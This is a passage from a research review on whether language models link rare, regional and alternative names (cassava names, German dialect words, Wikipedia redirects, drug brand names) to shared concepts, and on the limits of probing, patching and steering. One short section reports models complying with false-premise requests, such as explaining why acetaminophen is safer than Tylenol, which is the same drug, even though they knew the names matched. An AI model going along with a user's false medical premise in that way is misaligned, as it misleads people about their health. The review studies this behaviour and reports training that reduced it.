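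A rotation can also line up concepts that a model keeps separate, as Zhou and colleagues showed with models that were each trained on only one language. Results without a rotation are therefore better evidence of sharing. In one version of the test, Llama 2 13B matched 59.3% of French concepts to the right English ones without a rotation.

Abstract concepts, such as happiness, aligned better than physical ones. In Llama 2 13B, the French scores were 63.5% for abstract concepts and 50.1% for physical ones. Peng and Søgaard attribute this to frequency, since the median abstract word in their list appeared 12,787 times in English Wikipedia and the median physical word 5,122 times. They did not compare abstract and physical words of equal frequency, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

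Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Bible translations, where words for things people can see and touch matched across languages more often. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues compared how languages divide up meanings, not how models represent them. But if frequency is the right explanation, a plant name's rarity can cancel out the advantage it should get from referring to something concrete.

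### Bavarian and Mainz words

Researchers can use dialects to study rare words in a language that a model otherwise knows well. For each of 10,000 German words, Litschko and colleagues found the ten most similarly spelled Bavarian words, giving 100,000 pairs. Native speakers judged that about 11,000 of these were direct translations and 7,000 were inflected forms. The rest were unrelated.

The researchers asked nine models to classify the pairs and also to translate the Bavarian words into German. Both scores in the table are out of 1.

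| Model | Classifying pairs | Translating into German |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 0.058 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.567 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.399 | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.428 | 0.563 |
| Llama 4 17B | 0.368 | 0.582 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.436 | 0.379 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.499 | 0.494 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.496 | 0.483 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.418 | 0.586 |

Some of the low scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle Bavarian, because Mistral 7B failed to follow the instructions in 76% of its translations and Llama 4 in 44% of its classifications.

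Mistral 123B, the best classifier, mislabeled 26% of the direct translations as unrelated, making about 2,900 false splits. It also mislabeled 8% of the unrelated pairs as translations, making about 6,500 false merges because there were many more unrelated pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen lookalikes, so false merges would probably be less common among words picked at random.

Models often recognised a Bavarian word as the translation of a German one but failed to translate it. The reverse also happened. A model seems able to connect two words well enough for one task but not for another, which is hard to explain if it simply holds either one concept or two.

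Spelling had a strong effect, with the models doing worse the more letters differed between the Bavarian word and the German one. Mistral 123B classified *Basketboispuia* as unrelated to German *Basketballspieler*, "basketball player", which is eight letter changes away. Adding an example sentence helped six of the nine models translate but often made the larger models slightly worse at classifying word pairs.

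Models do much worse on a dialect dictionary whose words may look nothing like Standard German. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the Mainz dialect, which includes words such as *Bitzelwasser* (sparkling water) and *Aaweiderworschd* (a pickled cucumber). Twelve models correctly defined an average of 4.2% of the dialect words, compared with 86.9% of words from an English dictionary. The best model reached 6.3%, or 9.2% when shown 50 similarly spelled dialect words with their definitions.

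Mistakes in the data can't explain such a large gap, since the researchers found serious errors in only 6% of the 100 entries they checked. But the Mainz words have several disadvantages compared with the English ones. They are rarer, belong to a mostly spoken dialect and sometimes have old-fashioned meanings. The models also saw each word without a sentence around it. They may have no useful concept at all for many of the Mainz words, which would put those words at the bottom of the graded view's scale.

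### Dialect compared with random noise

If rarity alone mattered, a dialect should cause about as much trouble as random misspellings, which are also rare in training text. Yang (2026) compared the two in *The Dialect Tax*, using reasoning problems written in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English.

One test compared gradients, which should be similar if a model learns the same thing from both versions of a problem. The table shows the average similarity across nine models to the gradient of a standard English text.

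| Text compared with the standard version | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated standard English text | 0.57 |
| Same text, 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| Same text, random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 |
| Same text, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| Same problem in African American Vernacular English | 0.35 |
| Same text, random capitals | 0.34 |
| Same text, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

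The table supports a weaker claim than Yang's conclusion that the dialect version is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. Random capitals lowered the similarity even more than dialect did, without changing the meaning, so this measure must depend heavily on how a text looks. It is therefore poor evidence that the models have separate concepts for the two dialects.

Switching to the dialect lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while noise and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Yet of all these versions, the dialect had the final-layer hidden states most similar to those for standard English. Two texts can therefore have very similar hidden states and still lead to different answers.

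This is a problem for a simple version of the graded view, because garbled words are also rare but did less harm. Yang trained no models, so could not establish the cause. A model may have learned to correct typing errors, which appear in every kind of text, but not to treat a dialect as equivalent to the standard language.

### Separating frequency, spelling and token splitting

A rare word is often spelled unlike its common equivalent, and the tokenizer usually splits it into more pieces. Its rarity, its spelling or the splitting could weaken its connection to the shared space.

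Models tend to score lower on languages that tokenizers split more heavily. *ALEE* (2026), a test of how well models represent sentences in many languages, reports correlations of −0.52 to −0.79 between splitting and score on three sets of texts. Across six varieties of Romansh, a small language of Switzerland, the correlation was −0.99. But a tokenizer splits a language heavily partly because it was trained on little text in that language, and a model trained on little of the language would score badly in any case.

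Some languages make it easier to separate the effects of splitting from those of rarity. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that a language's script predicts heavy splitting better than the amount of available text does. A tokenizer for the Qwen3 models used more than four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, although Hindi has plenty of text. Many Latin-script languages with less text were split much less. Researchers could therefore compare words that are equally common but split to different degrees.

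Yang tested splitting more directly by feeding nine models single characters instead of their usual tokens. If splitting caused the gap between dialects, this should have closed it. The gap instead widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A probe on the hidden states could still tell the dialects apart at least 86% of the time.

How a tokenizer splits a word may still matter during training. Yang changed the tokens only after the models had learned from ordinary ones, but Blum and colleagues found that training on single characters from the start helped facts carry over. These results suggest that the way a tokenizer splits "macaxeira" matters more when the model is learning the word than when a user types it.

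Having seen a spelling in one language can help a model predict it in another, even when the meanings differ. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) tests how well models trained on Dutch and English predict words that exist in both languages. Words with the same meaning in both, such as "water", were easier to predict than other words, but their frequency in English explained this. False friends, such as *room*, which means "cream" in Dutch, were also easier to predict, even after accounting for their frequency in Dutch. Similar spelling could likewise encourage a model to wrongly merge *yuca* with yucca.

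A word's frequency may also matter less than the text around it. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) describes small models trained on text in which some words were replaced by foreign ones, as when bilingual people mix languages. The researchers ranked each word's correct translation among other words of similar frequency. On a scale from 0 to 1, mixing raised the typical rank by 0.064 for words that had appeared inside foreign sentences and by 0.045 for words that had not been involved in the mixing. A rare regional name might therefore gain from links between more common words, even if no text pairs it with "cassava".

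Kawasaki's study of regional Spanish suggests that scores also depend on how closely a country's vocabulary resembles that of the dominant variety, Spain's. In the multiple-choice version, this resemblance mattered more than how much text the country had online. When models judged one word at a time, the amount of text mattered more, and Equatorial Guinea fell from third place to last. These patterns are tentative because the study covered only 21 countries.

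The models also did worse on items with more competing names (correlations between −0.47 and −0.55). Cassava has dozens of names, so it would be a hard item by that measure, although the test covers only who uses each name.

### Local names for plants and foods

No study appears to have examined how language models internally represent local names for plants or foods. The Mainz dictionary contains a few food words, but Bui and colleagues tested only the definitions that models wrote. Some large datasets about living things would be little help for such a study. According to *CrypticBio* (2025), two earlier datasets give only one common name for each species. *CrypticBio*, a collection of images and names of easily confused species, adds more English names, so that *Bellis perennis* appears as common daisy, English daisy and lawn daisy. It also offers a tool for adding names in other languages.

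Researchers could test the graded view directly with existing methods. They could count how often each name for cassava occurs in an open training collection, put the names into matched sentences, and patch their hidden states into a prompt about another plant. They would need to patch each name separately, because an average over many names could hide the failure of a rare one. If the graded view is right, *macaxeira* should bring up cassava less reliably than *mandioca*, and more of its errors should be broader terms or other root crops. To separate the possible causes, the researchers would need names that are equally rare but differ in spelling or number of tokens.

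## Whether different names for a thing reach the same stored facts

If a model has one concept for "cassava" and "manioc", it should recall the same facts about the plant under either name. With separate concepts, it would recall some facts under only one name, and on the graded view this would happen more often with rare names.

Researchers have tested this mainly with English names for people, organisations and drugs. Staying within one language makes failures easier to interpret. If a model correctly answers an English question about where Pelé was born but fails when the same question uses his full name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento, the cause must be the name. When a model gives a fact correctly in German but not in Japanese, the cause could be the language, the script or the name.

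### Whether the names of one thing cluster together

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in the hidden states of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used about 164,500 English sentences that mention 7,877 entities, such as particular people, places and organisations. Because a hidden state can't reflect later words, they gave the models each sentence twice in a row and took the hidden state at the name's last token in the second copy.

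They averaged the hidden states of each entity's mentions to find its centre, then assigned each mention to the nearest centre. They scored the resulting clusters with F1, which combines purity and inverse purity.

Two things make the task harder. One is an ambiguous name, such as "Oxford", which can mean the city or the university. The other is an entity whose names look very different from each other. To measure this, the researchers counted the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another:

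difference between two names = letter changes needed / letters in the longer name

An entity's name-variation score is the average difference between its names, taken over all pairs. The difference between two names is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. "Manioc" becomes "mandioca" with two insertions, so their difference is 2/8, or 0.25. "Cassava" is six changes from "manioc" (6/7, or 0.86) and six from "mandioca" (6/8, or 0.75), so the average for the three names is 0.62. For "cassava", "singkong" and "muhogo", the average is 0.96.

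Sakata and colleagues summarised each model's results as the area under a curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly an average F1 over easy and hard cases. At their best layers, the models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names. On varied names, GPT-2 scored 0.66 and the other four models scored just over 0.8. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers grouped the data differently for each. The table shows how the scores changed across the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B.

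| Layer | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0, a hidden state reflects only the token itself, so Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together. By layer 8, the model has used the rest of the sentence to separate them. It has also brought different names for the same entity closer together, but they move apart again in later layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that they move apart because those layers are predicting the next word.

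All the models did noticeably worse on entities whose names differed by more than 0.8 on average. Llama 2 7B, for example, had an F1 of only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés". Many regional names for cassava differ by at least as much.

### Reducing hidden states to 20 dimensions

These scores don't come from the original hidden states, which have 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2 7B. With that many dimensions, even random numbers scored 0.99. Each mention helps determine its own entity's centre, and random points in such a large space are all about equally far apart, so this small influence is enough to make that centre the nearest.

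To avoid the problem, Sakata and colleagues reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis. This method uses the correct entity labels to find directions along which mentions of the same entity lie close together and mentions of different entities lie far apart. A high score therefore means much the same as a successful probe, and doesn't show that the names cluster in the full hidden states.

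The reduction may also inflate the scores. Sakata and colleagues don't describe separate test data for this step, so they may have chosen the directions using the same mentions they scored. Random numbers scored only 0.01 in 20 dimensions, but the researchers generated them at that size instead of using the labels to reduce a larger set, so the comparison can't show how much the labels helped.

FastText, an older set of word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, is a better comparison because it went through the same reduction. It scored 0.61 on varied names, not far below GPT-2. The larger models scored well above it, so they probably connect many names that look different. Some of the larger models' advantage could come from the topic of the sentence, since text about a basketball team tends to mention basketball whichever name it uses for the team.

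Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers depend on which name is used for an organisation. They gave Llama 2 7B sentences to complete about when organisations were founded and where their headquarters are. The most common answer made up 71% of answers on average for 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar, and 39% for 20 whose names were very different. Some disagreements were small. For example, the model dated the "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and the "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845. Organisations with very different names may also be less well known, which could lower consistency even if the model connected their names well.

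In another test, they patched a name's hidden state into a question that asked Llama 2 13B which of two similar entities it meant. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on entities with well-separated clusters, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

### The same question under two names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, and the researchers chose 33 labels that mark different names or spellings for the same thing.

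RedirectQA contains 14,672 facts, such as a person's occupation or birthplace, from the public database Wikidata. Each fact has a question that uses the standard name, which is the title of the Wikipedia article. Another 15,888 questions ask for the same facts using alternative names. The researchers wrote every question in two ways and tested 13 models, which had to answer from memory. The table shows some answers from one of these models, Pythia-12B.

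| Standard name | Alternative name | Question | Answer under standard name | Answer under alternative name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Jack Back | Occupation | DJ (right) | Actor (wrong) |
| José García Castro | Pepillo II | Sport | Baseball (wrong) | Soccer (right) |
| J. M. Coetzee | J M Coetzee | Birthplace | Cape Town (right) | Cape Town (right) |
| Stan Coveleski | Stan Covaleski | Occupation | Baseball player (right) | Actor (wrong) |

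A pair of questions counts as consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong. A model that knows very little can therefore be highly consistent, so Nishida and colleagues also reported results for just the pairs in which the model answered correctly when the question used the standard name.

No model was fully consistent. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, caused the fewest changes. Alternative names and abbreviations caused the most, and common errors such as misspellings generally fell in between. Among abbreviations, initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of names were easier, and Nishida and colleagues suggest this is because some keep words from the standard name.

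The same explanation probably applies to spelling variants. "J M Coetzee" gives a model nearly the same tokens as "J. M. Coetzee", including the distinctive surname. "NYT" shares no words with "The New York Times", so the model must have learned that they go together. Good results on spelling variants are therefore weak evidence that models connect names that look different. Regional names such as "singkong" and "cassava" are more like a pseudonym and a real name than like two spellings of one name.

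Spelling variants are still useful as a rough baseline. A model is unlikely to have separate concepts for a name with and without full stops, so if its answer changes between the two, the more likely cause is that it is sensitive to wording in general. Some of the changes seen with pseudonyms and abbreviations must have the same cause.

Nishida and colleagues give more detailed figures for a preliminary test of Pythia-12B, which used 14,489 pairs from an earlier set of questions.

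| | Right under standard name | Wrong under standard name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. This understates the problem, because the model was wrong under both names in nearly half the pairs. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly under the standard name, it got 2,821 (40%) wrong under the alternative.

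A model could fail in this way for two reasons. It might hold one set of facts about a person but often fail to reach it from the alternative name. Or it might hold a separate set for each name, with fewer facts under the alternative. The 608 pairs in which only the alternative name worked could help decide between these explanations, because a model with separate sets would sometimes store a fact only under the alternative name.

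But those pairs could also occur if a model stores a single set of facts. The Wikipedia title isn't always the name that works best for a model. "José García Castro" is made up of common Spanish names, so it may not identify anyone in particular, while "Pepillo II" is more distinctive. Some of the 608 answers may also be correct guesses, since soccer is a likely sport for any Spanish athlete.

### Name frequency and entity frequency

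The frequency of names in training text gives another way to compare the views. If a model learns about each name separately, its accuracy on questions that use "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" should depend on how often it has seen that name, and thousands of extra mentions of "Pelé" should make no difference. If all the names share one concept, only the total number of mentions should matter.

Nishida and colleagues tested these predictions on ten models with public training data. A program linked each mention of a name in the training text, or in a tenth of it for the OLMo 2 models, to a Wikipedia entity. The name frequency is the number of times the exact name in the question refers to the entity, and the entity frequency is the number of mentions under all its names. After removing cases with a count of zero, the researchers had about 4,300 fact-name pairs for each collection of text.

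The two frequencies tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one predicts accuracy once the other has been taken into account:

partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

In the partial correlation for entity frequency, *r*₁ is the correlation between entity frequency and accuracy, *r*₂ is the correlation between name frequency and accuracy, and *r*₃ is the correlation between the two frequencies. For example, if each frequency had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, and the correlation between them was 0.50, each would have a partial correlation of 0.12. The table gives the results for four of the models, using the logarithms of the frequencies.

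| Model | Standard names: entity frequency | Standard names: name frequency | Alternative names: entity frequency | Alternative names: name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For standard names, the results look like full sharing, since entity frequency predicts accuracy and the frequency of the name itself adds almost nothing. For alternative names, both frequencies usually help predict accuracy, as the graded view expects. Fully separate concepts can't easily explain why mentions under other names matter, and full sharing can't explain why the alternative name's own frequency does.

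The evidence is still fairly weak. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The program that linked names to entities also makes mistakes, so its count for any one name is an estimate. Entity frequency might predict accuracy partly because it helps correct errors in that count, even if the model learned about each name separately. Facts about famous people may also be easier to guess.

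Entity frequency still predicted accuracy in every model when Nishida and colleagues kept only alternative names with more than ten mentions, so very rare names don't explain the whole pattern. Name frequency still mattered in the OLMo 2 models, but its effect was no longer statistically significant in the Pythia and OpenSciRef models.

Across the four sizes of OLMo 2, the frequency of alternative names mattered more in larger models. From the 1B to the 32B model, the partial correlation for name frequency rose from 0.084 to 0.114, while the one for entity frequency fell from 0.125 to 0.065. If larger models shared more facts between names, name frequency should matter less as models grow. Perhaps the larger models already know most facts about well-known entities, so their remaining mistakes depend more on the name. The Pythia models don't show this trend.

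Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names refer to the same thing, with questions such as whether "NYT" is an initialism for "The New York Times". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true pairs and on false pairs, was 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It accepted only a third of the true pairs. However, Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, so it may do poorly on yes-or-no questions in general.

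### Swapping brand and generic drug names

Drug names are a better test of whether a model that can state that two names refer to the same thing also uses that fact. Many drugs have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and one or more brand names, such as Advil. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions. Doctors removed questions in which the swap changed the meaning, for example because the brand was a cream and the question described an injection.

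Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average when the drug names changed. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%, although Gemini 1 Pro improved from 69.4% to 73.4%. In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched more than 97% of brand names to the right generic names. Many of them could therefore match two names for the same drug but still answered some questions differently when the name changed.

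The graded view offers one explanation, because brand names are much rarer than generic names. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

Memorised exam questions are another possible cause. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma for eight-word sequences from the exams and found overlap for 99% of the test questions in one exam and 34% in the other. If a model has memorised a question, changing a drug's name may disrupt its recall of the answer without affecting the facts it has stored about the drug. Results from versions of Llama 3 8B with further medical training support this explanation. These versions scored much higher than the base model on the original questions, but their accuracy fell by 14 or 15 points after the swap, twice the base model's drop.

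Accuracy fell less on the exam with more overlap, which is the opposite of what this explanation seems to predict. Gallifant and colleagues think the high overlap limited the fall, perhaps because the models had memorised those questions so well that changing one word made little difference. If so, overlap would help explain both a large fall and a small one, so it is weak evidence for either.

### Clues in the name itself

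Many generic drug names also have a standard ending that shows the drug's class, information that brand names often lack. For example, replacing "atorvastatin" with "Lipitor" removes the ending "-statin", which marks a group of cholesterol drugs. A model could do worse after such a swap because it has lost this clue, even if it ties both names to one concept.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models rely on these endings. They took 653 real drug names and replaced the beginning, the ending or both with invented letters. "Ampicillin", for example, could become "dimicillin" or "dimiglimto". They then compared how likely a model was to choose the right definition for each version:

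affix score = (*p* with real ending only − *p* with invented name) / (*p* with real name − *p* with invented name)

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 for the version with only the real ending, and 0.2 for the fully invented name. The score is (0.7 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.71, so the ending alone accounts for most of the model's apparent knowledge.

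OLMo 3 7B appeared to rely mainly on the name's ending for 12–18% of the drugs tested, according to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) from Ai2, which develops OLMo. For another 51–59%, the model responded to the real name much as it did to an invented one. It relied more on endings when a drug's name was rarer in its training text, with a correlation of −0.21 between frequency and affix score in the multiple-choice test. OLMo 3 7B is a small model, and larger ones may know many more of the drugs.

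Relying on endings can also make a model mix up two different things. OLMo 3 7B described the drug antazoline using facts about naphazoline. When Mo and colleagues patched hidden states from a name with a real ending into a run with an invented one, the effect at the name's last token was strongest in roughly layers 2 to 10. Sakata and colleagues found the clearest clusters close to those layers, so some of those clusters may also depend on clues in the names.

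The descriptive names of Chinese medicines can mislead models. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all of them old or small, to list the ingredients of 220 medicines. The models often took names literally or added common herbs such as liquorice. One model's accuracy in judging whether a given list of ingredients was correct rose from about 50% to 82% when it could consult the official Chinese pharmacopoeia.

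A regional name can also reveal part of its meaning. Indonesian *ubi kayu* literally means "wood tuber", so a model could guess that the name refers to a starchy root without connecting it to cassava.

### Knowing that two names match and using it

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would treat two names for one drug as different drugs. For each of 50 pairs of names, the models received a request based on a false premise, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused 21.

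These models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in the earlier study. When the researchers allowed them to refuse and prompted them to recall how the drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained that the two names meant the same drug. The original failures are therefore poor evidence that the models hold separate concepts for the two names. The models could probably have recognised the link but followed the user's false premise instead.

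Training can make models use what they know more reliably. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to reject 300 requests of this kind. It then refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training examples, up from 12 before the training, and gave the right reason in 79 cases. Both models they trained this way also improved on requests about writers and their pseudonyms.

Later work on drugs adds little direct evidence about recall. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict whether two drugs interact, and the results changed only modestly when synonyms replaced the drug names. But some prompts also described the drugs' chemical structure or biological targets, which are the same under any name. Without extra training, the open models did little better than chance, so changing the names could not have lowered their accuracy much.

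Drug brand names used mainly in one country would be closer to regional plant names. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can read handwritten prescriptions from India and name the active ingredient. Doctors rarely write the ingredient down, so models have to work it out from the brand name. The task is realistic, but a model could give the wrong ingredient either because it misread the handwriting or because it did not know the brand.

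### From English names to regional names

It is uncertain how far these results apply to "singkong" or "macaxeira". RedirectQA and the study by Sakata and colleagues are entirely in English, and the tests of Western drug names used mainly English text. Regional names often belong to different languages, and the evidence on recall across languages suggests that this difference makes facts harder to share between names. Most of the models tested are also well behind the best current ones. Newer models probably know more names and more of the facts, so the error rates are likely out of date.

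Writers also often put a drug's brand and generic names side by side, as in "sertraline (Zoloft)", which gives a model many chances to learn the link. Many regional names lack this advantage, and a model may see "macaxeira" next to "cassava" far less often. Models pair drug names in their own answers too. In an audit of mental health advice, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted 5,974 answers that named the antidepressant sertraline or its brand, Zoloft, and 1,370 of them gave both names. Among all 5,974, the brand name appeared in 35.3% of answers to people asking for themselves and 16.5% of answers to clinicians.

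Questions about plants also tend to contain more clues than questions about a person's birthplace. Someone who asks how long to boil *macaxeira* has shown that it is food, so a model could give a plausible answer without identifying the plant. To test whether the name reaches the facts about cassava, researchers would need to ask for a fact that isn't true of most root vegetables, such as the danger of cyanide.

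## Whether the shared representation controls what the model does

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Even if a probe can detect that "cassava", "singkong" and "muhogo" name one plant, the model might still answer questions about muhogo from facts it associates only with that word. On the shared view, the common representation should control the answers. On the separate view, it may exist but have little influence, because each language links its words to facts separately. On the graded view, its influence should be weaker for rarer names.

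### Information the model can do without

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes tiny models that held information they did not appear to need. The models were trained to close brackets in the right order, so after "([{" they had to close the curly bracket first. In harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of how many brackets were open correlated at 0.67 with the true number, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not lower the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely spaced pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection.

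Further tests showed that the removed directions do help determine where the model attends. Removing information at one place can therefore have no effect even though the model used it at an earlier step. These models had only two layers, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is in chat models.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the model's sparse features by how closely they aligned with a probe that detects whether a statement is true, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When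 the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a thing and its category can be read from the representations of all four models tested, but that changing the relevant directions often had only a weak effect on Qwen3 14B's predictions. A probe might likewise show that a model represents *macaxeira* as a root crop, even though this doesn't affect its cooking advice.

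### What each method can show

| Method | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Similarity | The model represents two names in similar ways at one layer |
| Probe | The hidden states contain some piece of information |
| Activation patching | Whatever differs between two hidden states can change the output |
| Steering | Moving along a direction can change the output |

Similarity can mislead when names differ in length. Hidden states in most models share a large common component, and averaging over several tokens cancels much of what is specific to each one. If the specific parts are random and independent, the expected similarity between two unrelated averages is roughly

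similarity = *c* / (*c* + *s* / *n*)

where *c* is the squared length of the common component, *s* is the typical squared length of the specific part, and *n* is the number of tokens. If *s* is three times *c*, two unrelated one-token words score 0.25 and two unrelated three-token words score 0.50. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that this effect is large enough to dominate comparisons between languages. Rare names usually have more tokens, so averaging could make them look more alike than common names, the reverse of what the graded view predicts.

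A probe can succeed by memorising words. A probe trained on sentences with "cassava" and "singkong" could learn each word separately and reveal nothing about what they share. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks researchers use to check for this. Researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels just as well. For regional names, a simpler check is to train the probe on some names and test it on others.

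Patching can produce effects that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example with a small circuit that sorts inputs into two classes. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from one class makes the circuit assign it to the other. In one case the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input, so it doesn't show how the circuit normally decides. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports similar effects in ordinary language models when researchers train an intervention to replace part of a hidden state.

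Copying a whole hidden state from a real run avoids some of this risk. Averages over several languages, which Dumas and colleagues used, are less safe because no single word produces them. Patching one place at a time also misses interactions between parts of the model. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), an explanation can fit every such measurement and still wrongly predict what happens when two parts change together. A patch at the last token of "macaxeira" could fail because the model also relies on the earlier tokens.

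Steering can change a model's behaviour without showing where a concept is stored. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that many different directions changed behaviour in the same way. So a direction that makes a model talk about cassava may not be the model's concept of cassava, and the same is true of directions for harmfulness. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the examples used to build the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when those examples point in different directions.

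### Steering with sparse features

Sparse features offer a more selective way to steer. The network that finds them is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a list of feature activations *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the features' directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *z*₁ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. For Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer used an autoencoder with about 262,000 features, 100 to 150 of which were active at a time.

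In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) choose features for a language by comparing real text with random tokens. They run about 100 sentences in, say, Polish through the model, along with 100 strings of random tokens. They keep the features that are active in every Polish sentence and discard those that are also active in every random string, because these respond to things like punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five features per language usually remained. Removing the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected other languages, but removing the English features made almost no difference.

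The final step is to add the chosen features to a hidden state. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares average feature activations in the target language with those in other languages and uses the difference, *w*, as follows:

1. Encode the hidden state *h* as feature activations *z*.
2. Add α*w* to *z*, where α sets the strength.
3. Decode the result into a new hidden state.
4. Add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which is *h* − decode(*z*).

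The last step matters because the autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the four steps simplify to

new *h* = *h* + α(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …)

This is ordinary steering along a direction built from features, so the warning about many directions having the same effect still applies.

### Changing the language and keeping the content

*Multilingual Steering by Design* tests how well this method changes the output language. The model receives a prompt in one language, such as German, to translate an English sentence, and steering pushes it towards another language, such as Arabic. The study covers 21 languages and compares three sets of features for each model: one trained on Wikipedia text in all 21 languages, one trained on the same amount of English Wikipedia text, and a public set. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation,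 and COMET is a trained model's estimate of translation quality.

| Model and layer | Features | Output in the intended language (%) | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English only | 52.2 | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | Public set | 45.0 | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0 | 22.5 | 73.3 |
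| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | English only | 60.9 | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Public set | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

Without steering, Gemma answered in the language of the prompt 75.5% of the time, with a COMET score of 85.1. Steering therefore overrode the prompt in about half of cases and kept much of the meaning. At layers 6 and 40, however, the new features almost never produced the intended language.

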